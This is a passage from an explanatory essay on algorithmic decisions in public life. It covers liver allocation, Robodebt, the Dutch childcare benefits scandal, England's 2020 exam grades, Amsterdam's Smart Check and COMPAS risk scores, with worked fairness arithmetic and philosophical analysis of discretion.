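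The standard reply is that designers can write such claims in as constraints, which are conditions a decision must meet before the computer maximises anything. In 1974 Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, described rights similarly, as limits on what we may do to pursue our goals. Suppose there are 100 livers and enough patients like the two in the table. Giving every liver to a 60-year-old yields 250 years by the five-year measure. Reserving 20 for 25-year-olds yields 226, so fairness appears to reduce the total by 24 years. Measured over a lifetime, the same rule raises the total from 1,150 years to 1,520.

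The liver policy already has constraints of this kind. Patients in the most urgent danger come before anyone ranked by benefit score. If a liver is suitable for splitting and a child can use part of it, surgeons must split it, even if an adult needs the whole organ. More recently, in December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority for hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times longer than adults, under a rule that put them behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over.

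This answers much of Rawls's objection, at least as an objection to algorithms. A committee could also maximise a total by hand, and a computer can follow a rule that forbids it. Narayanan and colleagues still see a tendency in practice for automation to favour utilitarian aims, because they are easier to calculate. For instance, no committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, so the algorithm leaves out what patients deserve. Perhaps it should, since many doctors would not want to punish patients for their habits, but the difficulty of quantifying desert is a poor reason to leave it out.

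### Values without a common scale

The British Liver Trust describes three goals that the designers considered. Need favours the sickest patient, utility favours the one who would live longest after the operation, and benefit favours the one whose life it would extend the most. The trust points out that the goals can't all be weighted equally, because each would put a different patient first.

Some philosophers think that choosing weights can't always settle such conflicts. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. One test is to improve one option slightly and see whether it becomes the better one. Suppose one patient has a 20 percent chance of dying within a year, while another is in little danger but has been too ill to work for three years. A committee might find neither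 patient's claim to treatment stronger. If the claims were exactly equal, raising the first patient's risk to 21 percent should make that claim stronger, but many people would still be unable to choose. Sceptics reply that the claims may be comparable even if the committee is unsure how they compare.

An institution with one liver to allocate still has to choose who receives it. The designers of an algorithm can put one value strictly ahead of another or give each a weight. The BMJ commentary argues that having to choose between these is an advantage because it makes the values explicit. Its example is a new American system for allocating organs, which ranks patients by a weighted mix of factors such as urgency and predicted survival.

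The reply doesn't justify the weights. Someone with a score of 71.3 appears to have a stronger claim than someone with 71.2, even if the values behind the scores don't support ranking one above the other. Officials could treat near-ties as ties and draw lots, or let a doctor decide. They also have to be careful about where a value such as "quality of life" enters the formula. Counting a patient's misery on the waiting list would help people whose illness is hard to live with, but adjusting the years after a transplant for their quality, as some health bodies do in other decisions, gives lower priority to disabled people.

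### Reasons that change with context

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, doubts that moral reasons have fixed weights. According to his position, moral particularism, a fact that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but it may give me none if I learn that you stole it from a library. Similarly, a long wait usually strengthens a patient's claim to a liver, but perhaps not if the patient has already turned down several good ones.

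This is a serious problem for a simple points system. If a score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, each extra unit of *x*₁ adds *w*₁ points whatever the value of *x*₂. But designers can add a third term, *w*₃*x*₁*x*₂, so that each unit of *x*₁ adds *w*₁ + *w*₃*x*₂ points. If *w*₃ is negative, a large enough *x*₂ can cancel or reverse the effect of *x*₁. Models built from decision trees learn many such interactions without anyone listing them, and a large language model can take in details that no database has a field for.

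Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a related argument against particularism in 2000. People learn to use words such as "fair" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. It would be a mystery how anyone managed this if the cases had no pattern in common. A machine might also learn such a pattern, even if nobody could write it down as a rule. Dancy's view also counts at least as much against printed guidelines and statutes as against trained models.

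Checking what the model has learned is the harder problem. As in Moor's example of grading, no later event shows which judgements about what patients are owed were correct, so a flexible model may reproduce the prejudices in its examples along with the good sense. It may also be much harder to inspect than a points system, which is a drawback when people object that a weight is unjust.

### Who notices, and who can object

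Constraints and flexible models can meet most of these objections once somebody has noticed which claim was left out of an algorithm. Patients identified the liver list's five-year cap in 2015, and understanding it took no philosophy or advanced statistics. PSC Support complains that some changes to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after they were agreed. Much of the fault here lies with the institution, which had been warned and could have changed the formula.

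The mathematics didn't require anyone to treat patients coldly, either. The Financial Times investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out by accident that the score existed. When she asked for an explanation, the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She later found a web app, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, and used it to see how strongly age affected the result. She also learned that her doctors could not override the score and that there was no appeal. A younger patient might accept that a liver should go to someone in greater danger, but it is cruel to leave her without an explanation or anyone who can reconsider her case.

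New constraints can't fully replace that second look, because whoever writes them has to anticipate the cases that will need them. Constraints can also conflict, as when one rule favours children, another favours whoever has waited longest, and only one liver is available. Aristotle's equity, the correction of a general rule in a particular case, is meant for such situations. The British system already leaves some room for it. About half of donated livers come from people whose hearts had stopped, and these go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support calls this route a lifeline for some of its members and wants to keep it until a new scheme has been shown to be fair.

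## What happened when governments automated decisions about benefits and grades?

Staff across public services once commonly had the kind of freedom that transplant doctors keep for some livers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because rules never cover every case and staff have to decide the rest. This freedom to choose among lawful outcomes is usually called discretion. Senior officials have more formal authority, but Chang and Brewer (2022), discussing Lipsky, note that front-line staff are more likely to affect citizens' lives. Lipsky thought no government could remove discretion completely, but he also recognised that overworked staff ration their time and tend to favour clients who are easy to help.

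Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers had removed much of the discretion once held by front-line officials. These officials had vanished from parts of some large public agencies, leaving system analysts and software designers as the key people. Bovens and Zouridis thought that technology had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but they asked who would control the designers' own discretion and how an agency could stay fair in difficult cases. In a later update, Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) described human judgement of each case as something these agencies used to have.

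### Robodebt's arithmetic

When Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015, a person's benefit legally depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office only had employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits with no other income. To calculate the debt, suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150.

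| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | not assessed | $175 |
| **Supposed overpayment** | **none** | **$425** |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,525, and a 10 percent penalty brings it to $6,077.50, although this person reported every dollar correctly. Averaging also understated their pay while they were working, but they weren't claiming benefits then, so nothing offset the invented debt. The method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, which many people on benefits don't.

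The comparison with tax records began before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of the earlier practice by a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, ask the employer for details. Robodebt set out to review 866,857 possible overpayments with as little staff involvement as possible, and left recipients to disprove the debts.

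Some people had to account for pay from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Anyone who had moved house might never see the letter, in which case the software averaged their income and raised a debt. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging.

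The older reviews had reasonably treated a mismatch between two sets of records as a reason to ask someone a question. The harm came from the decision to treat a mismatch as proof.

### Who knew, and what they did

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the whole package to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure.

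Staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, according to The Canberra Times. She retired in 2017 after nobody acted on her warning. A separate investigation into officials' conduct found a culture in which managers often saw criticism as delaying government policy, SBS reports. The investigation also found that two former department heads had breached the public service code a total of 25 times.

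Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. The department followed their directions in those cases and didn't appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. Few people could learn of the decisions because the tribunal did not publish them at that level. When one woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule.

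Equity is seriously limited as a safeguard. Correcting individual cases helped the people who complained, but it also helped the department keep an unlawful rule for everyone who didn't. Someone needed to treat the exceptions as evidence against the rule.

A second court case ended the scheme in November 2019. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts worth $1.751 billion. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry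 into the scheme. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred no one for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

Compensation is still under way. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further $475 million on June 23, 2026, on top of the refunds and about $112 million paid out in 2022. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new settlement averages $3,800 each. Those who choose an individual assessment of their losses must wait until at least mid-2028.

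### Australian systems after Robodebt

Australia has since had two more disputes about software that leaves no room for discretion. The first concerned job seekers who didn't meet conditions such as attending appointments. Parliament had changed the law so that cancelling someone's payment required human discretion, but nobody changed the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments* reports that the Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. Quality checks had missed the problem for more than two years, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*.

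The dispute over care for older people is larger and still unresolved. Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much help at home an older Australian receives. It assigns one of eight levels, worth between $10,731 and $78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. An assessor visits the person and enters the answers, but cannot change the result. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they would be able to use clinical judgement. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, explained in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026) that if an applicant appeals, the reviewer can only order a new assessment, after which the algorithm decides again.

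The government's reason has some merit, since funding is limited and overrides could bring back some of the inconsistency between assessors. But consistency requires only that similar people get similar results, and a tool that misses something important about a person will treat them like people who need less.

In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and called for a law allowing officials to replace a clinically inappropriate result. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test how often the algorithm was wrong. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold, which suggests widespread dissatisfaction, though some of it may be with the budget. A Senate committee also called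 for an override in November, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The government has so far offered a narrower route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands pay for childcare and claim much of the cost back from the tax authority. From 2013 the authority used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. A civil servant did extra checks on applications with high scores. Citizenship was one of the model's inputs, and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

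The model also adjusted itself as results came in, and Amnesty International argues that this created a discriminatory loop. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 foreign parents and 1,000 Dutch parents, and that 10 percent of each group's applications contain errors. If officials check 200 applications from foreign parents and 100 from Dutch parents, they will find about 20 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that learns from the number of errors found, without allowing for the number of checks, will rate foreign parents as twice as risky, and officials will then check even more of them.

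The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). This is strong evidence that the tax authority discriminated, though the figure covers its whole approach to fraud and not just the model.

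The rule that officials applied after a check ruined families. If a parent could not account for all the childcare costs, or had not paid their own contribution in full, the authority could demand back the entire benefit for the year. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the state pays €9,000 and the parent should pay €1,000 but can show payments of only €800. Under a proportionate rule, the state would pay 90 percent of the €9,800 accounted for, and the parent would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed €9,000. Tens of thousands of parents received such demands, which, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, sometimes reached six figures over several years and several children. The authority also suspended benefits. Couples separated, and some parents died by suicide.

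The courts could have stopped this. Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the authority could take account of what a parent had paid. Parliament had not changed the law, so the court could have adopted this more humane reading from the start. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

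Both the algorithm and the repayment rule harmed families, though many accounts blame only the algorithm. If officials had chosen families by lottery, the repayment rule would still have ruined them, though there would have been less discrimination in who was chosen. With a proportionate rule, the model would still have discriminated, but a parent who had made a small mistake would have faced a small bill. Some families got into trouble without the model playing any obvious part. In 2014, for instance, officials stopped payments to hundreds of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used. According to a Politico article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it was unclear why one of the mothers it profiled had become a target.

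People could have made exceptions at several points, including when civil servants checked high-scoring applications. But Amnesty International found no meaningful human oversight of the model, and officials believed that the law gave them no discretion over repayment. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

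### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ministers had told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years, as the Economics Observatory explains.

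Ofqual described its method in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, the model worked out what share of a school's students should get each grade in each subject. In simplified form:

share this year = past share + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *p* is the share expected for past years' students, given their earlier exam results, *q* is the same figure for this year's students, and *r* is the fraction of this year's students whose earlier results were on record. If this year's students had done better at 16 than their predecessors, the school received a few more high grades. The model then assigned the grades in order of the teachers' ranking.

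If a class had 25 students, nobody at the school had received an A\* in the subject in recent years, and that year's group looked much like earlier ones, the model gave the best student an A at most, however brilliant they were. If one student in 25 usually failed, the student ranked last failed too, even if the teacher thought their work deserved a D. In a class of this size, only the ranking affected the results, not the teacher's grades. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were too unreliable. That tended to help fee-paying schools, which have more small classes.

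The results came out on August 13. Ofqual had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' grades and raised about 2 percent, according to Tes (2020). The Guardian reported that 3.5 percent had fallen by two grades or more. The government replied, in the Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020), that 96 percent of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or one grade away from it. That is true, but a student could lose a university place by one grade.

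There was nevertheless a good case for some standardisation. Without it, 37.7 percent of grades would have been A or A\* instead of 27.6 percent. Students with strict teachers would have been at a disadvantage, and students from other years would have had to compete with students whose grades were unusually generous. The method also did not clearly discriminate against students from poorer families, and Ofqual concluded in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) that they had been treated fairly.

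The stronger complaint was that the model could deny students the grades they deserved. An exam gives a student from a weak school the chance to do better than anyone there has done before, and the model took that chance away. Before the results came out, a briefing in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a freedom-of-information release of emails, warned that students would be judged on their school's past attainment instead of their own merit. The model could reproduce the national pattern of grades quite well and still give many students grades that had little to do with their work.

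Teachers knew the students and could have spotted the exceptions, but they could only move one student up the ranking by moving another down, and no ranking could give a student an A\* if the model had allotted the school none. Ofqual looked for students for whom the model might be unreliable and concluded in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) that appeals were essential. But the original grounds for appeal were mostly errors in data or procedure, so a student couldn't appeal simply because they deserved a better grade.

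After four days of protests, the government gave up on making exceptions to the model's results and gave all students their teacher's grade, or the calculated grade if that was higher. About two-thirds of students had at least one A-level result upgraded, according to TeachingTimes' *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (2021), and teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than results in earlier years. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the algorithm had held down grades across the country, as ministers had asked. They abandoned that aim once they saw how it affected individual students.

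### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed Smart Check with the childcare scandal in mind. Its main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of trouble rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to an account published by the Pulitzer Center, an American funder of journalism. The designers chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's score. They also sought advice from the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. Its members worried about bias and the use of personal data, and identified specific variables that might lead to discrimination. The team made changes before the pilot, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

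To correct the first version's bias against people without Dutch citizenship, the designers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less until the model wrongly flagged different groups at similar rates. This worked on the old cases, but on real applicants in 2023, Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. Reweighting balances errors in one set of cases, and the balance can fail when the next applicants are different. The city discovered this only because it ran a pilot and measured the results by group, which the Dutch tax authority had not done before it used its own model nationwide.

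Accounts differ on why the city dropped Smart Check. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot succeeded by its chosen measures, but the city council shared the Participation Council's concerns and so ended it. Lighthouse Reports found that performance had got worse. Its analysis carries more weight because it used the model and the pilot data. The accounts could both be partly right, since politicians who already disliked the system would have had little reason to defend it after poor results.

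Some critics would have objected even to good results, such as equal error rates, because they thought that asking for help should not make a person a suspect. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) recounts that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was shocked to hear that it planned to score every welfare applicant.

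Amsterdam's staff could make exceptions more easily than officials in the other cases, because a person examined each flagged application and another person decided on the benefit. Politicians could also end the experiment while it was still small. Ending it didn't remove bias from the city's welfare checks, though, because Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who had biases of their own.

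## What do risk scores do to bail and sentencing?

American judges can overrule the risk scores they receive, as Amsterdam's caseworkers could, but the judges' decisions are about someone's liberty. At a bail hearing, a judge sets the conditions under which a defendant can go home before trial. At sentencing, the judge punishes a guilty person, so what the person deserves matters as well as what they might do next.

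### What COMPAS takes in and gives out

The best-known tool is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe designed it to help prison and probation staff place, supervise and treat offenders. Judges began to see the scores later, when staff attached them to presentence reports. Much of what the public knows about this use comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

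Staff fill in COMPAS from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. The program then scores the defendant from 1 to 10 on three risks: misconduct before trial, any reoffending, and violent reoffending. A separate section lists needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, so defendants can see their scores and many of their answers, but not how much each answer counted.

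The scores compare a defendant with people who had similar histories, much as an insurer sorts drivers into groups. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

If 60 of every 100 people with a certain score go on to reoffend, the score can't show whether a particular defendant belongs with the 60 or the 40. Some people object that this judges an individual by a group, but that objection would rule out nearly all prediction, because a judge's hunch also comes from earlier defendants who seemed similar. The difficulty is greater for punishment, because other people's later crimes can't make this defendant deserve a longer sentence.

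Risk can still matter if a sentence has other purposes, such as protecting the public. One compromise is to use blame to set the range of acceptable sentences and risk to choose within it. Indiana's highest court took a narrower view, which the Wisconsin judges quoted with approval. It allowed scores to influence how someone serves a sentence, for example under supervision instead of in prison, but not its overall length. Under either approach, two equally blameworthy people can receive quite different treatment because of what other people with similar records did.

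### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three scales. The judge received them in a report with a warning that such scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited Loomis's scores anyway as a reason for a heavier sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

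Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score based his sentence on group data instead of his individual case, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments, with no dissents. It reasoned that he could check the answers about his record, including 12 arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. It held that a sentence remains individual if the judge weighs the score alongside other facts. It also found that ignoring the difference between men's and women's reoffending rates would make the scores less accurate for both. However, Loomis had not brought a constitutional equal protection claim.

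But the court also limited what judges may do. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
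- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions, not for sentencing.

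These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge had named the risk assessment when ruling out probation, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The higher court accepted this. If judges would give the same sentence without a score, there is little point in showing them one. If a score does change the outcome of a close case, it is hard to see why it wasn't determinative. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to draw the line by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that an appeal court would struggle to test.

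The warnings don't tell a judge how much to discount a score, either. A judge who reads that studies have raised questions about race can't know whether a score of 8 should be a 6. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses in each case. She said the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers.

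### The dispute over racial bias

Two months before the Loomis ruling, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

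Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-scoring Black and white defendants had reoffended. Both sides described the data correctly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that when one group reoffends more often than the other, the pattern ProPublica found follows from the equality Northpointe defended.

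Her proof needs four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rated high risk.

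Take a group of *n* people. Of these, *pn* reoffend, and the tool rates *pn* × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. These are the correct high ratings. For every correct high rating there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong high ratings. To get the false positive rate, divide that by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who don't reoffend. The *n* cancels out, leaving:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

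If two groups reoffend at different rates, and a risk score has the same positive predictive value (the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend) and false negative rate (the share of reoffenders labelled low risk) for both, its false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk) can't be the same for both. Suppose half of group A and 40 percent of group B reoffend, and the score has a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent for each group. Its false positive rate is then about 43 percent for group A and 29 percent for group B.

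| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffend, rated high risk | 390 | 312 |
| Don't reoffend, rated high risk | 260 | 208 |
| Don't reoffend, in total | 600 | 720 |
| **False positive rate** | **43%** | **29%** |

In both groups, 60 percent of high ratings are correct. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are about one and a half times as likely to receive a high rating as those in group B. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so any tool with equal PPV would have produced some imbalance. Critics of ProPublica thought it had counted too many scores as high, but Chouldechova also found a considerable imbalance at a stricter cut-off.

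The conflict would disappear if the base rates were equal or the tool never wrongly rated anyone high risk. More accurate tools can shrink the gap, but crime is hard to predict. The recorded difference between 51 and 39 percent may partly reflect where the police make arrests. The algebra holds whatever causes the difference, but a court that treats the recorded difference as a difference in conduct may repeat an earlier injustice.

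### Choosing between the measures

Equal PPV matters most to a judge who sees a high score and needs to know what it means for the defendant. If a high score meant a 70 percent chance of reoffending for white defendants and 50 percent for Black defendants, the judge would be wrong to treat the two alike. Equal false positive rates matter most to defendants who are not going to reoffend. They can fairly ask why their chance of being wrongly rated high-risk should depend on how often other members of their race commit crimes.

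The harm depends on what courts do with the scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk one penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who wouldn't reoffend, the average penalties of two groups then differ by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. If the sentences were 18 months and 6 months, those in group A would serve 12 × (0.433 − 0.289), or about 1.7 months longer on average than those in group B. If a high score led to drug treatment or help with housing instead, being wrongly rated low risk might be the worse mistake.

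A court could reduce false positives in group A by using a higher cut-off for that group. But it would then treat people with the same predicted risk differently because of their race, which would probably be unlawful in the United States. It would also miss more reoffenders in group A. Their victims have a claim to fairness too, and many of those victims may also belong to group A.

Even with only one group, setting the cut-off is a moral choice. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as wrongly rating someone high risk. By the formula used earlier for Amsterdam's threshold, a ratio of 2.6 would justify a high rating for anyone with more than a 28 percent chance of reoffending. A ratio of 15 would lower the threshold to about 6 percent, so a court could jail people who had an almost 94 percent chance of not reoffending.

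### How Kentucky's judges used their scores

All these calculations assume that judges act on the scores, which they often don't. Kentucky has formally assessed defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider the risk level and recommended against money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants.

Researchers had mostly studied what scores should do in theory. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson wrote that there was "virtually no evidence" on how they affected jailing, crime or racial disparities in practice. She found that the share of Kentucky defendants released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared because judges were returning to their old habits,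 The Intercept (2020) reports. The share of defendants who actually got out of jail rose less, from 63 to 67 percent according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), a small fraction of the increase that full compliance would have achieved. Some of the people who no longer had to pay would presumably have found the money anyway.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same policy to separate the effect of recommending a decision to the judge from the effect of predicting what the defendant will do. Kentucky's judges already had the predictions before June 2011, and officials calculated them the same way afterwards, but the recommendations were new. Albright compared cases just below the line between moderate and high risk, where the new recommendation was lenient, with cases just above it, before and after the change. After allowing for judges who had previously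 ignored the risk level, she estimated that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in these borderline cases.

Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything about these defendants from a score. Albright suggests that the recommendation made judges more willing to be lenient because whoever had designed it would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't show what individual judges were thinking.

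Something similar may have happened in Virginia with a score for sex offenders. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence, and no score lowered it, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after courts adopted the score. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that several judges said a low score offered some protection if a lenient sentence later drew public anger. Such an effect would be good if judges had been too harsh out of fear, but not if the score left out good reasons for their longer sentences.

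### Youth in Virginia

Virginia's other score covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud, and judges were often more lenient with young defendants than it recommended. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it planned to give a quarter of nonviolent offenders probation or a shorter jail term instead. From July 2002, courts across the state used a points checklist to identify the lowest-risk people. If someone scored below the cut-off, the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment.

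Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine points added for five or more previous spells in jail or prison as an adult. An older person with that record would probably also get points for earlier convictions.

These points make sense as a forecast, but they conflict with the mercy courts have long shown young people. Young people are more impulsive and more easily led by friends, and this immaturity makes them more likely to reoffend but also less to blame for their current offence. Stevenson and Doleac point out that if sentencing aimed only to lock up those most likely to reoffend, prisons should be full of young people.

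Virginia's judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older defendants to avoid the usual jail or prison term. This was true of both high-scoring and low-scoring defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges knew something about these young people's risk that the checklist missed. They built their own prediction model and found no sign that judges departed from the official score in cases where the new model disagreed with it. Judges were also more lenient with women and unemployed people, which suggests mercy, although the data can't show their motive. If judges were being merciful, some of the apparent errors in the New York bail simulation may also have been leniency towards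 the young.

After the risk score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had fully complied with the score, so their discretion prevented most of the increase.

Some of what remained may have come from misunderstanding. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes an argument by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin that judges could unknowingly treat youth as a "blame-aggravator". A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may think the defendant has a hardened character, when much of the score came from the defendant's youth. In a survey the group cites, only 29 percent of Virginia judges said they were very familiar with their risk assessment tool. Courts could reduce this problem by showing how many points came from age. This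 is easy to do with a public checklist, but outsiders cannot work it out if the formula is secret.

Virginia gained little from using risk scores. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not fall, because judges became more lenient towards people with a ticked box but harsher towards people without one. The published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so a court that refuses to punish people for being young gives up much of a score's potential benefit. Many people would accept that loss, although part of it falls on future victims of crime.

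### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

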